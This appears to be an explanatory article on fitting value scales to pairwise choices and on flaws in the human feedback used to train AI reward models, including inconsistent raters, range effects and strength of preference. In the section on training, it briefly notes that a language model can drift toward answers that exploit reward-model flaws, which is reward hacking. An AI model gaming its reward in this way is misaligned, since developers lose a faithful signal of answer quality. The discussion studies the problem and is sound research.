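The first person seems to care four times as much as the third, but only chooses more carefully. An analyst who compares the fitted values of two groups can easily mistake tiredness or confusion for weak preferences. At the other extreme, if everyone chooses A over B, the fitted difference has no upper limit.

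Rates of substitution avoid this problem, just as they do with ratings. Doubling the noise halves the effects of both money and time, so their ratio stays the same. This works only if the noise affects choices about money and time equally.

### Data that no scale can fit

Analysts often fit the Bradley-Terry model without checking whether it holds. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove results for cases where it doesn't. A set of choice probabilities fits the model if and only if each option can be given a positive score so that the odds of choosing one option over another equal the ratio of their scores. This condition always holds if the winning and losing options are drawn independently from two separate pools. It can fail if, for example, someone creates the winning text by editing the losing one.

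When the condition fails, fitting gives the Bradley-Terry model closest to the data, with closeness averaged over pairs and weighted by how often people compared each pair. The scale therefore depends on which pairs people are shown. The table shows the model fitted to the 73%, 73% and 80% from before.

| Which pairs people compared | A over B | B over C | A over C | Fitted difference between A and C |
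|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equally often | 69% | 69% | 84% | 1.63 |
| A with C ten times as often as the others | 67% | 67% | 81% | 1.42 |
| A with C a tenth as often as the others | 72% | 72% | 87% | 1.92 |

The people and their choice probabilities are the same in every row, but the fitted difference between A and C is 35% larger in the last row than in the middle one.

Collecting more data doesn't correct a model that people's choices don't follow. Pukdee and colleagues simulated choices that followed the model and choices that broke it, designed so that the same value scale was the best fit to both. As the number of choices rose from 128 to 131,072, the average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points when the choices followed the model, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 points when they broke it. The fitted values approached the same scale in both cases, so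 a scale that settles as data is added is not evidence that the model is right.

Dong and colleagues start with an extreme case, in which a group prefers the first of three options to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, each time by two to one. On any scale, the three differences in value around this loop must add up to zero. But to match the two-to-one preferences, each difference would have to be the log of 2, and the total would be three times the log of 2. The model therefore fits best when all three options have the same value, which predicts 50% for every pair.

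They also prove that the fitting error has two parts. The first comes from ignoring differences between options. If an analyst describes flats only by rent, two flats with the same rent must get the same value, even if one is much closer to work. The second is disagreement that no single scale can represent. A more detailed description reduces the first part but can increase the second, because it reveals more comparisons on which the group's preferences conflict.

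In experiments with simulated choices and with real preferences about jokes and sushi, total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. The increase in error at higher levels of detail probably reflects difficulty in finding the best fit. A richer description that includes everything in a simpler one can reproduce any scale the simpler one allows, so its best possible fit cannot be worse. A simple description can also hide disagreement without resolving it.

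### Adding range and magnitude

Some choices break the model because people's trade-offs depend on the list. An analyst can build this into the model, as in the range models described earlier. For options that differ in price and travel time, one simple version is

log odds of A over B = −(β + γR + δM)(price_A − price_B) − θ(time_A − time_B)

where R is the range of prices on the list and M is the highest price. The term in the first brackets is the effect of each dollar, and θ is the effect of each hour. A negative γ means normalization, a positive γ means contrast, and a negative δ is a magnitude effect of the kind seen in the jacket problem.

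The table gives made-up results for three groups who see different prices but the same travel times. In every group, each hour of travel lowers an option's value by 2.

| Prices shown | Range | Highest price | Effect of each dollar | Value of an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 to $120 | $20 | $120 | 0.10 | $20 |
| $80 to $120 | $40 | $120 | 0.08 | $25 |
| $180 to $220 | $40 | $220 | 0.06 | $33 |

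The first two groups differ only in range, so γ is −0.02 divided by 20, or −0.001. The last two differ only in the highest price, so δ is −0.02 divided by 100, or −0.0002. That leaves β at 0.144.

With only the first group, the analyst would know that each dollar counts for 0.10 but could not divide this among β, γ and δ. With only the first and third groups, the analyst could not separate the effects of the range and the highest price, because the two would rise together. Adding respondents would not help in either case. The survey has to vary the range and the magnitude separately, as Baron's second experiment did.

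*Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice* (2020) proves a similar result for a model in which the weight of each attribute depends on the average attributes of the options shown. With two attributes, the data must include at least three lists whose averages do not lie on a straight line. Lists that average $100 and 60 minutes, $110 and 70 minutes, and $120 and 80 minutes would not be enough. *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data* (Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander, 2019) uses a more flexible model that can detect effects of the other options even if researchers don't specify in advance which attributes cause them.

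Random assignment matters here too. If richer shoppers tend to see more expensive lists, their indifference to $5 will look like a magnitude effect. *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* (2021) describes this problem in two real data sets. The other options seemed to strongly affect choices, but the effect disappeared once the analysis allowed for differences between the people choosing. The effect remained in a set of hotel bookings.

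Noise can also look like a range effect. If a wide list confuses people, they choose more randomly, and the effects of price and time both shrink. An analyst who looked only at price would conclude that each dollar mattered less. In the made-up results above, the effect of an hour stays at 2 while the effect of a dollar falls, which suggests a real change in the trade-off.

Even a model that fits well does not show which range gives the person's true rate of substitution. It predicts that the person will value an hour at $20 with one list and $25 with another, and the analyst still has to choose between them. For a decision about real options, it is natural to use the range and magnitude of those options in the formula.

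## Human comparisons as training data for AI systems

AI developers ask raters which of two answers from a language model is better, fit a value scale to the raters' choices, and train the model to produce answers that score highly on that scale. Errors in the scale therefore affect what the model learns to do.

### From choices to a trained model

Liu and colleagues illustrate the process with an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgments of answers from many language models. Someone asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma", and another names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source. The person prefers the second answer.

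Developers use many human choices between answers to train a reward model, which takes a question and an answer and returns a score. It is usually a language model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Training adjusts the model so that the difference between two answers' scores predicts which answer people choose, as in the Bradley-Terry model. Because the reward model learns from the text of the answers, it can score answers that nobody has judged.

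The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The aim is to maximize

average score − τ × distance from the original model

where τ sets the strength of the penalty for straying. Without the penalty, the language model could drift towards answers that exploit flaws in the reward model. Some methods skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the choices, but they assume the same link between choices and values.

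Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list three assumptions behind this process: that each person has a preference between the answers, that the task captures it, and that combining many people's judgments recovers the truth when they disagree. Other researchers have already challenged the third, arguing that disagreement can reflect real differences in values. Ghafouri and colleagues challenge the first two, partly because people may construct preferences as they answer.

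### Different scores for similar items

They searched two datasets for people who had scored similar items differently. In PRISM, people score a model's answers on a 100-point scale. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 requests to an AI system. The scale ran from 0, illustrated by a question about the weather in Seattle, to 100, illustrated by a question about trafficking children.

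Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find pairs of requests with similar meanings that the same person had dealt with. They called a pair inconsistent if the person's two scores differed by at least 15 points.

| Dataset | Similar pairs | Inconsistent pairs | Median person's rate of inconsistency | Average gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 136 (19.9%) | 56.4% | 23.7 |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 (35.7%) | 36.7% | 16.3 |

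The PRISM figures conflict. If 80% of the gaps were below 15 points, the rest would have to average nearly 60 points for the overall average to be 23.7. An appendix reports 43,933 similar pairs at the same similarity threshold, of which 54.9% are inconsistent. The last two columns probably describe that larger set.

A more serious problem is that the software matched requests, while PRISM's scores are for answers. Of the 136 pairs counted as inconsistent, 135 had identical requests but only 65 also had identical answers. In most of the others, people gave different scores to different answers, which is not inconsistent.

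The researchers then examined 44 cases in which the request, the answer and the model were the same, so differences in the text could not explain the gap in scores. One person scored a friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers judged that in 25 of the 44 cases the person scoring had no real opinion to report. They attributed 14 cases to preferences constructed on the spot, four to mistakes, such as giving 47 points to an answer that only repeated the question, and one to a real but unsettled view.

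These labels depend heavily on interpretation. The researchers considered the topic when classifying each case, so it is unsurprising that they put every small-talk case in the "no real opinion" group. They also did not consider which other answers the person was scoring at the time. Someone might give a greeting 100 points after several useless replies and 50 after several excellent ones, which would be a range effect. Because the researchers selected cases with large gaps between scores, the cases cannot be used to estimate how often people score identical answers differently.

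### When a gap is the right answer

All 673 PluriHarms observations come from seven pairs of requests, and no pair contains two identical requests. Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions, from harmless to clearly harmful, of each of 5,692 starting requests. They kept at most two versions of any request in the final set of 150. Many of the similar pairs are therefore probably two versions of one request that were meant to differ in harm.

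Ghafouri and colleagues judged that three of the seven pairs asked for the same thing in different words:

| Subject of the two requests | Average harm, first wording | Average harm, second wording | People whose ratings differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of executives at Goldman Sachs | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding safety controls in a nuclear reactor | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

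Many people rated the two app requests very differently, but their differences went in both directions and nearly cancelled out, so a developer who averages over 100 people would hardly notice them. For the two reactor requests, the averages differ by 15 points, and surveying more people would not remove the gap. The wording may have swayed people, or they may have seen a real difference between the requests. The first is to increase reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms, which sounds more like sabotage than the second, a request for a plan to maximize power output.

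In the other four pairs, one request was more harmful in the researchers' view, so a large gap could be correct. Their own classification shows how much this matters. People's ratings differed by more than 15 points in 219 cases. Of these, 82 involved equivalent requests, 31 went in the wrong direction, and 106 went in the direction the researchers expected. Nearly half of the large gaps were therefore what a careful person should have given. Leaving them out reduces the rate of inconsistency from 36% to about 17%. (The paper defines these categories in two ways, and only the appendix's version fits the total of 240, which also includes gaps of exactly 15 points.)

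The rate was 29% for equivalent requests alone. This is a better estimate of how often people contradict themselves when rating harm, but it is based on three pairs of requests, and one researcher decided which pairs were equivalent.

### What happens when inconsistent people are removed

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the most inconsistent people from PluriHarms flips the majority's verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of requests, and shifts average ratings by about 13 points. For this analysis they did not use the 15-point gaps. They sorted the requests into themes, such as privacy and self-harm, and calculated

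inconsistency ratio = variance of a person's ratings within a theme ÷ variance of the same number of that person's ratings picked at random

A ratio of 1 means that a person's ratings vary as much within a theme as across all themes. People with ratios below the median gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than people with ratios above it.

That is the gap between the two halves of the group, which is larger than the effect of removing one. If the halves are equal in size, the overall average is midway between their averages, so dropping the less consistent half raises it by half the gap, or about 6.6 points.

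The 18.6% also seems too high. The researchers repeatedly drew five people at random and took the majority's verdict, with 50 points as the cutoff for harmful. Removing the less consistent half of the people changed the verdict for 17 of the 150 requests, or about 11%, while removing the more consistent half instead changed it for 11 requests. The reported figure may be the sum of the two results, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7%.

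The ratio is also a doubtful measure of inconsistency, because PluriHarms deliberately includes both mild and severe requests. Someone who gives 95 to every request that mentions children will have a lower ratio for that theme than someone who separates innocent questions from dangerous ones. Removing people with high ratios could therefore lose some of the most careful judges. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model. They also found that age, politics, education and other personal characteristics barely predicted the ratio, so developers could not use these to screen people in advance.

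### Easy cases and close calls

Asking the same question again avoids the problem of similar but different items. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They repeated six comparisons in every session, varying the order of the patients and their details. In the larger of their two studies, 52 people answered enough questions to be included in the analysis.

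In three of the comparisons, nearly everyone favoured the same patient, and people repeated their usual choice more than 99% of the time. In the other three, which were controversial, people departed from their usual choice 12% to 14% of the time. One of these was between a patient who would gain 10 years of life and had an elderly dependent, and a patient who would gain 20 years and had no elderly dependent but had spent less time on the waiting list.

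People took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, so haste does not seem to explain the changes. Their answers were also less stable when a model of their other choices gave the two patients similar scores, which suggests that the decisions were close.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session. Two models of the same person agreed on about 83% of possible comparisons, while models of two different people agreed on 78%. Even for simulated people who always followed a fixed rule, agreement was only 89%, because one session contains too few choices to determine a model precisely.

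These results support the view that ordinary feedback is often good enough. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, as in many routine quality judgments. They also accept that someone who chooses A over B 75% of the time may have a weak preference worth learning from. If two answers are almost equally good, it matters little which one a person picks.

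Research on AI judges also suggests that inconsistent judgments need not ruin a ranking. In *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), language models compared pairs of texts that people had already ranked, and the models' inconsistent verdicts were concentrated in close pairs. One small model, Gemma-3-4B, gave far more circular judgments than GPT-5.4-nano, but its agreement with the human ranking was not significantly lower.

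Developers increasingly need to know about pairs of answers that are close in quality. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which collected 25 human ratings per example, found that reward models' scores tracked people's ratings less well when answers were similar in quality or when people disagreed. Some decline is inevitable among similar answers, because there is less variation to track, but it is still a problem for a developer trying to make a good model slightly better.

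### Differences that people miss

People may split evenly between two answers because the answers are equally good. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, points out that they may also split evenly because an important difference is hard to see. For example, a fluent answer with a subtle factual error may get half the votes against a correct one, even though everyone would prefer the correct one after checking the facts.

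Xing models the choice as

log odds of choosing A over B = default + attention × true difference

The true difference is what the person would see after considering all the relevant information. Attention can vary from pair to pair, and the default covers influences such as the order or format of the answers. If the default is zero, a true difference of 0.4 with attention of 1 gives the better answer 60% of the votes. A true difference of 4 with attention of 0.1 gives the same result, so a reward model trained on the votes would treat the two cases alike.

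Uneven attention can put the wrong answer first. In one of Xing's examples, answers A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0. The table uses one of the scales for which Xing confirms the result.

| Comparison | True difference | Attention | Votes for the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A with C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% |
| B with C | 1 | 2.0 | 88% |

The majority is right about every pair. But if people compare each pair equally often, the Bradley-Terry model gives B a value of 1.11, A 0.98 and C 0, because B beats C so easily. More votes would only make this ranking more certain. They are also an inefficient way to make up for low attention, since halving attention roughly quadruples the number needed to tell which of two answers is better.

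Xing looked for signs of such distortion in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. The analysis covered 32 models and 15,001 votes, and measured how much of the variation in the log odds was cyclic, meaning that no single scale could reproduce it. The cyclic share was 4.2%, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where a single scale was correct (p = 0.008).

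This is a version of the multiplication check for ratios, applied to a whole group's choices. The failure is real but small, and counting ties as half a win for each model weakened the evidence (p = 0.06). Attention may not be the cause, because the votes came from many people asking different questions, and combining people with different values can produce the same pattern.

Response times might help to distinguish a slight preference from a strong one. Xing analysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Each choice gave almost no information about how much closer one bar was. Response time gave a little more, falling from an average of 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close to 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. But the experiment did not include the cases that worry Xing most, where a large difference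 is hard to notice. Someone who overlooks a factual error may choose quickly and confidently, so it is unclear whether response times would help in those cases.

### Ratings against choices

The way a question is asked affects people's feedback on AI answers, as it does their health judgments. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) asked people to rate answers one at a time from 1 to 7. Separately, people compared the same answers in pairs and either chose one or called them equal. The ratings and choices disagreed in 58% of 500 comparisons, mostly where the answers seemed close in quality.

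That figure includes cases in which two answers got the same rating but people preferred one of them, so not all the disagreements were reversals. Equal ratings were likely because people gave about 80% of the answers more than 4 out of 7. The choices were also noisy. When four people compared the same two answers, the fourth agreed with the verdict of the other three only 63% of the time, even counting half an agreement when just one side called the answers equal.

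The form of feedback also affected which reward model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on choices, both supplied by a language model, and used each to pick the best of several answers. When people evaluated the results by choosing, the reward model trained on choices improved on the original model by 11.2 percentage points, and the one trained on ratings by 5.3. When people evaluated them by rating, the model trained on choices improved by 4 points and the one trained on ratings by 5. A developer who trains and tests with the same form of question may therefore overestimate the improvement.

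Ratings also depend on what else is in the batch. Cooper and Yamagishi tested this in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech* (2023), using recordings from 187 sources, mostly computer-generated voices. In the original test, listeners heard voices of every quality and rated them from 1 to 5. New groups heard only the best half, quarter, eighth or sixteenth.

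None of the top 11 voices had received a rating of 1 in the original test. Listeners who heard only those 11 gave many 1s, and the average for the lowest-ranked voice fell by 1.28 points. The narrower range also made small differences clearer, and the number of pairs among the 11 that differed reliably rose from 2 to 25. Listeners still gave more high ratings than low ones, so they kept some sense of absolute quality.

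A 4 in a batch of poor answers may mean something different from a 4 in a batch of good ones, so a developer who combines old and new ratings could underrate the newer model. Published scores for the speech system Tacotron 2 fell from 4.53 in 2018 to 3.01 in 2022. Cooper and Yamagishi suspect that the later tests included better systems, although the tests also differed in other ways.

Direct comparisons may reduce this problem. In Baron's experiment on time and money, the other purchases on the screen shifted people's single ratings but had no reliable effect on their comparisons. But comparisons can also introduce biases. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), assertive, wordy or flattering language swayed AI judges more when they compared two answers than when they scored each answer separately. Separate scoring also produced far more ties when the answers were equally good. People may behave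 differently, so developers should test both forms on a sample before choosing one.

### Asking how much better an answer is

A choice between two answers doesn't show how much better the preferred one is. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give the example of two models that answer three questions. On one question, Model A avoids a dangerous medical error, and this is worth 100 points. On the other two, Model B has slightly better style, worth 0.2 points each time. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, but Model A is far more valuable.

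No training method that uses only people's choices between answers can always find the best model. Suppose two developers agree on which answer is better for every question, but different models are best for them because they disagree about which questions matter most. Their choices are identical, so any method must recommend the same model to both, and that model will be wrong for one of them.

As with the paintings, the share of people who choose an answer is a poor guide to how much better it is. Nearly everyone will choose an answer without an obvious spelling mistake over the same answer with one, and nearly everyone will choose correct medical advice over dangerous advice, although the difference in quality is much larger in the second case. Most datasets also contain only one comparison for each pair of answers, so they can't be used to measure this share for a given pair.

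Whitfill and Slocum had five people say how much they would pay to replace the worse of two answers with the better one, for more than 25,000 pairs. They reported that this took about 6% to 10% longer than just choosing the better answer.

In one experiment, the researchers compared models that differed on only three questions, so people could say which model they preferred overall. Training on amounts of money led to the preferred model 90% of the time, compared with 83% for training on choices. In a full training run, the two methods produced the preferred answer about equally often (51.6% and 51.1%). When each comparison was weighted by what people would pay, the figures were 56.7% for money and 52.8% for choices. Training on choices did better on style (66.7%, compared with 55.6% for money).

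These results suggest that stated amounts carry useful information about importance, but they do not show that $5 represents five times as much value as $1, which the method assumes. In the road safety survey described earlier, people would pay only 20% more for three times the reduction in risk. If people who judge AI answers do the same, their amounts will understate how serious the worst errors are, though probably by less than choices do.

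The researchers divide each person's amounts by that person's standard deviation to put everyone on the same scale. This can create a new distortion, because someone who happens to see only minor improvements will have a small standard deviation, and dividing by it makes those improvements look large.

Whitfill and Slocum ran three checks on the quality of their data, but none tested whether preference strengths add up. Such a check would be easy to add. If someone would pay $2 to go from answer A to B and $3 to go from B to C, they should be willing to pay $5 to go from A to C. The check requires three answers to the same question and a judgment of how strong the preference is for each of the three pairs, and few feedback datasets have both.

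### The missing test of range and magnitude

The speech experiment shows that ratings of AI output depend on the range of quality, but it does not show that people's trade-offs depend on it. For example, if a narrow range doubles the effect of every attribute on the ratings, the rate at which people trade one attribute for another stays the same. No published experiment appears to have tested whether the range or size of the amounts shown changes how people trade one feature of an AI's answers against another.

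Such a test needs features that people can count, such as factual errors and seconds of waiting. The errors should be highlighted so that nobody overlooks them. Researchers could randomly assign people to three groups, as in this design:

| Group | Errors per answer | Waiting time | Test pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide range of errors | 0 to 4 | 20 to 60 seconds | 2 errors after 60 seconds, or 4 errors after 20 seconds |
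| Wide range of waits | 2 to 4 | 0 to 60 seconds | 2 errors after 60 seconds, or 4 errors after 20 seconds |
| More errors | 8 to 10 | 0 to 60 seconds | 8 errors after 60 seconds, or 10 errors after 20 seconds |

The first two groups have the same maximum number of errors and the same maximum wait, so only the ranges differ. Normalization predicts that fewer people in the first group than in the second will prefer the slower, more accurate answer, and contrast predicts the opposite.

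The second and third groups differ only in the number of errors. A magnitude effect would make a difference of two errors seem less important when every answer has at least eight. But an answer with eight errors may already be useless, so caring less about two more would be reasonable. Researchers could reduce this ambiguity by telling people that someone will correct every error and that each correction takes a minute.

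Half of each group should rate the answers one at a time and the other half should compare them in pairs, which would show whether comparisons reduce range effects here too. With groups as large as those in Bondi and colleagues' job contract experiment, this design would need about 2,400 people.

### Collecting better feedback

The cheapest precaution is to repeat some questions. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 project. The repeats should include both easy and difficult pairs, because changing an answer on a difficult pair is normal, but frequent changes on easy pairs suggest that the person is not paying attention or has misunderstood the task.

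For important datasets, Ghafouri and colleagues also suggest writing a second version of 10% to 15% of items, with different wording but the same meaning. Several people should check that the two versions are equivalent, since the reactor example shows how hard this is to judge. People should also be able to say they are unsure, and to rate qualities such as accuracy and clarity separately.

To limit range effects, developers can assign answers to batches at random and include a few of the same reference answers in every batch. If the reference answers' scores shift between batches, the batches are not comparable. Including reference answers does not prevent range effects by itself. Cooper and Yamagishi cite an earlier listening experiment in which scores changed with the mix of recordings even though the reference recordings stayed the same.

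Developers who need to know how much better one answer is than another should ask for the strength of preference, at least for a sample of pairs. For some questions, they should collect judgments on all three pairs among three answers, on separate screens, to check whether the two smaller differences sum to the largest. They can also record response times with almost no extra effort. For high-stakes topics such as medical advice, giving people more time and help with checking facts may be more useful than collecting extra votes, because extra votes cannot reveal an error that nobody noticed.
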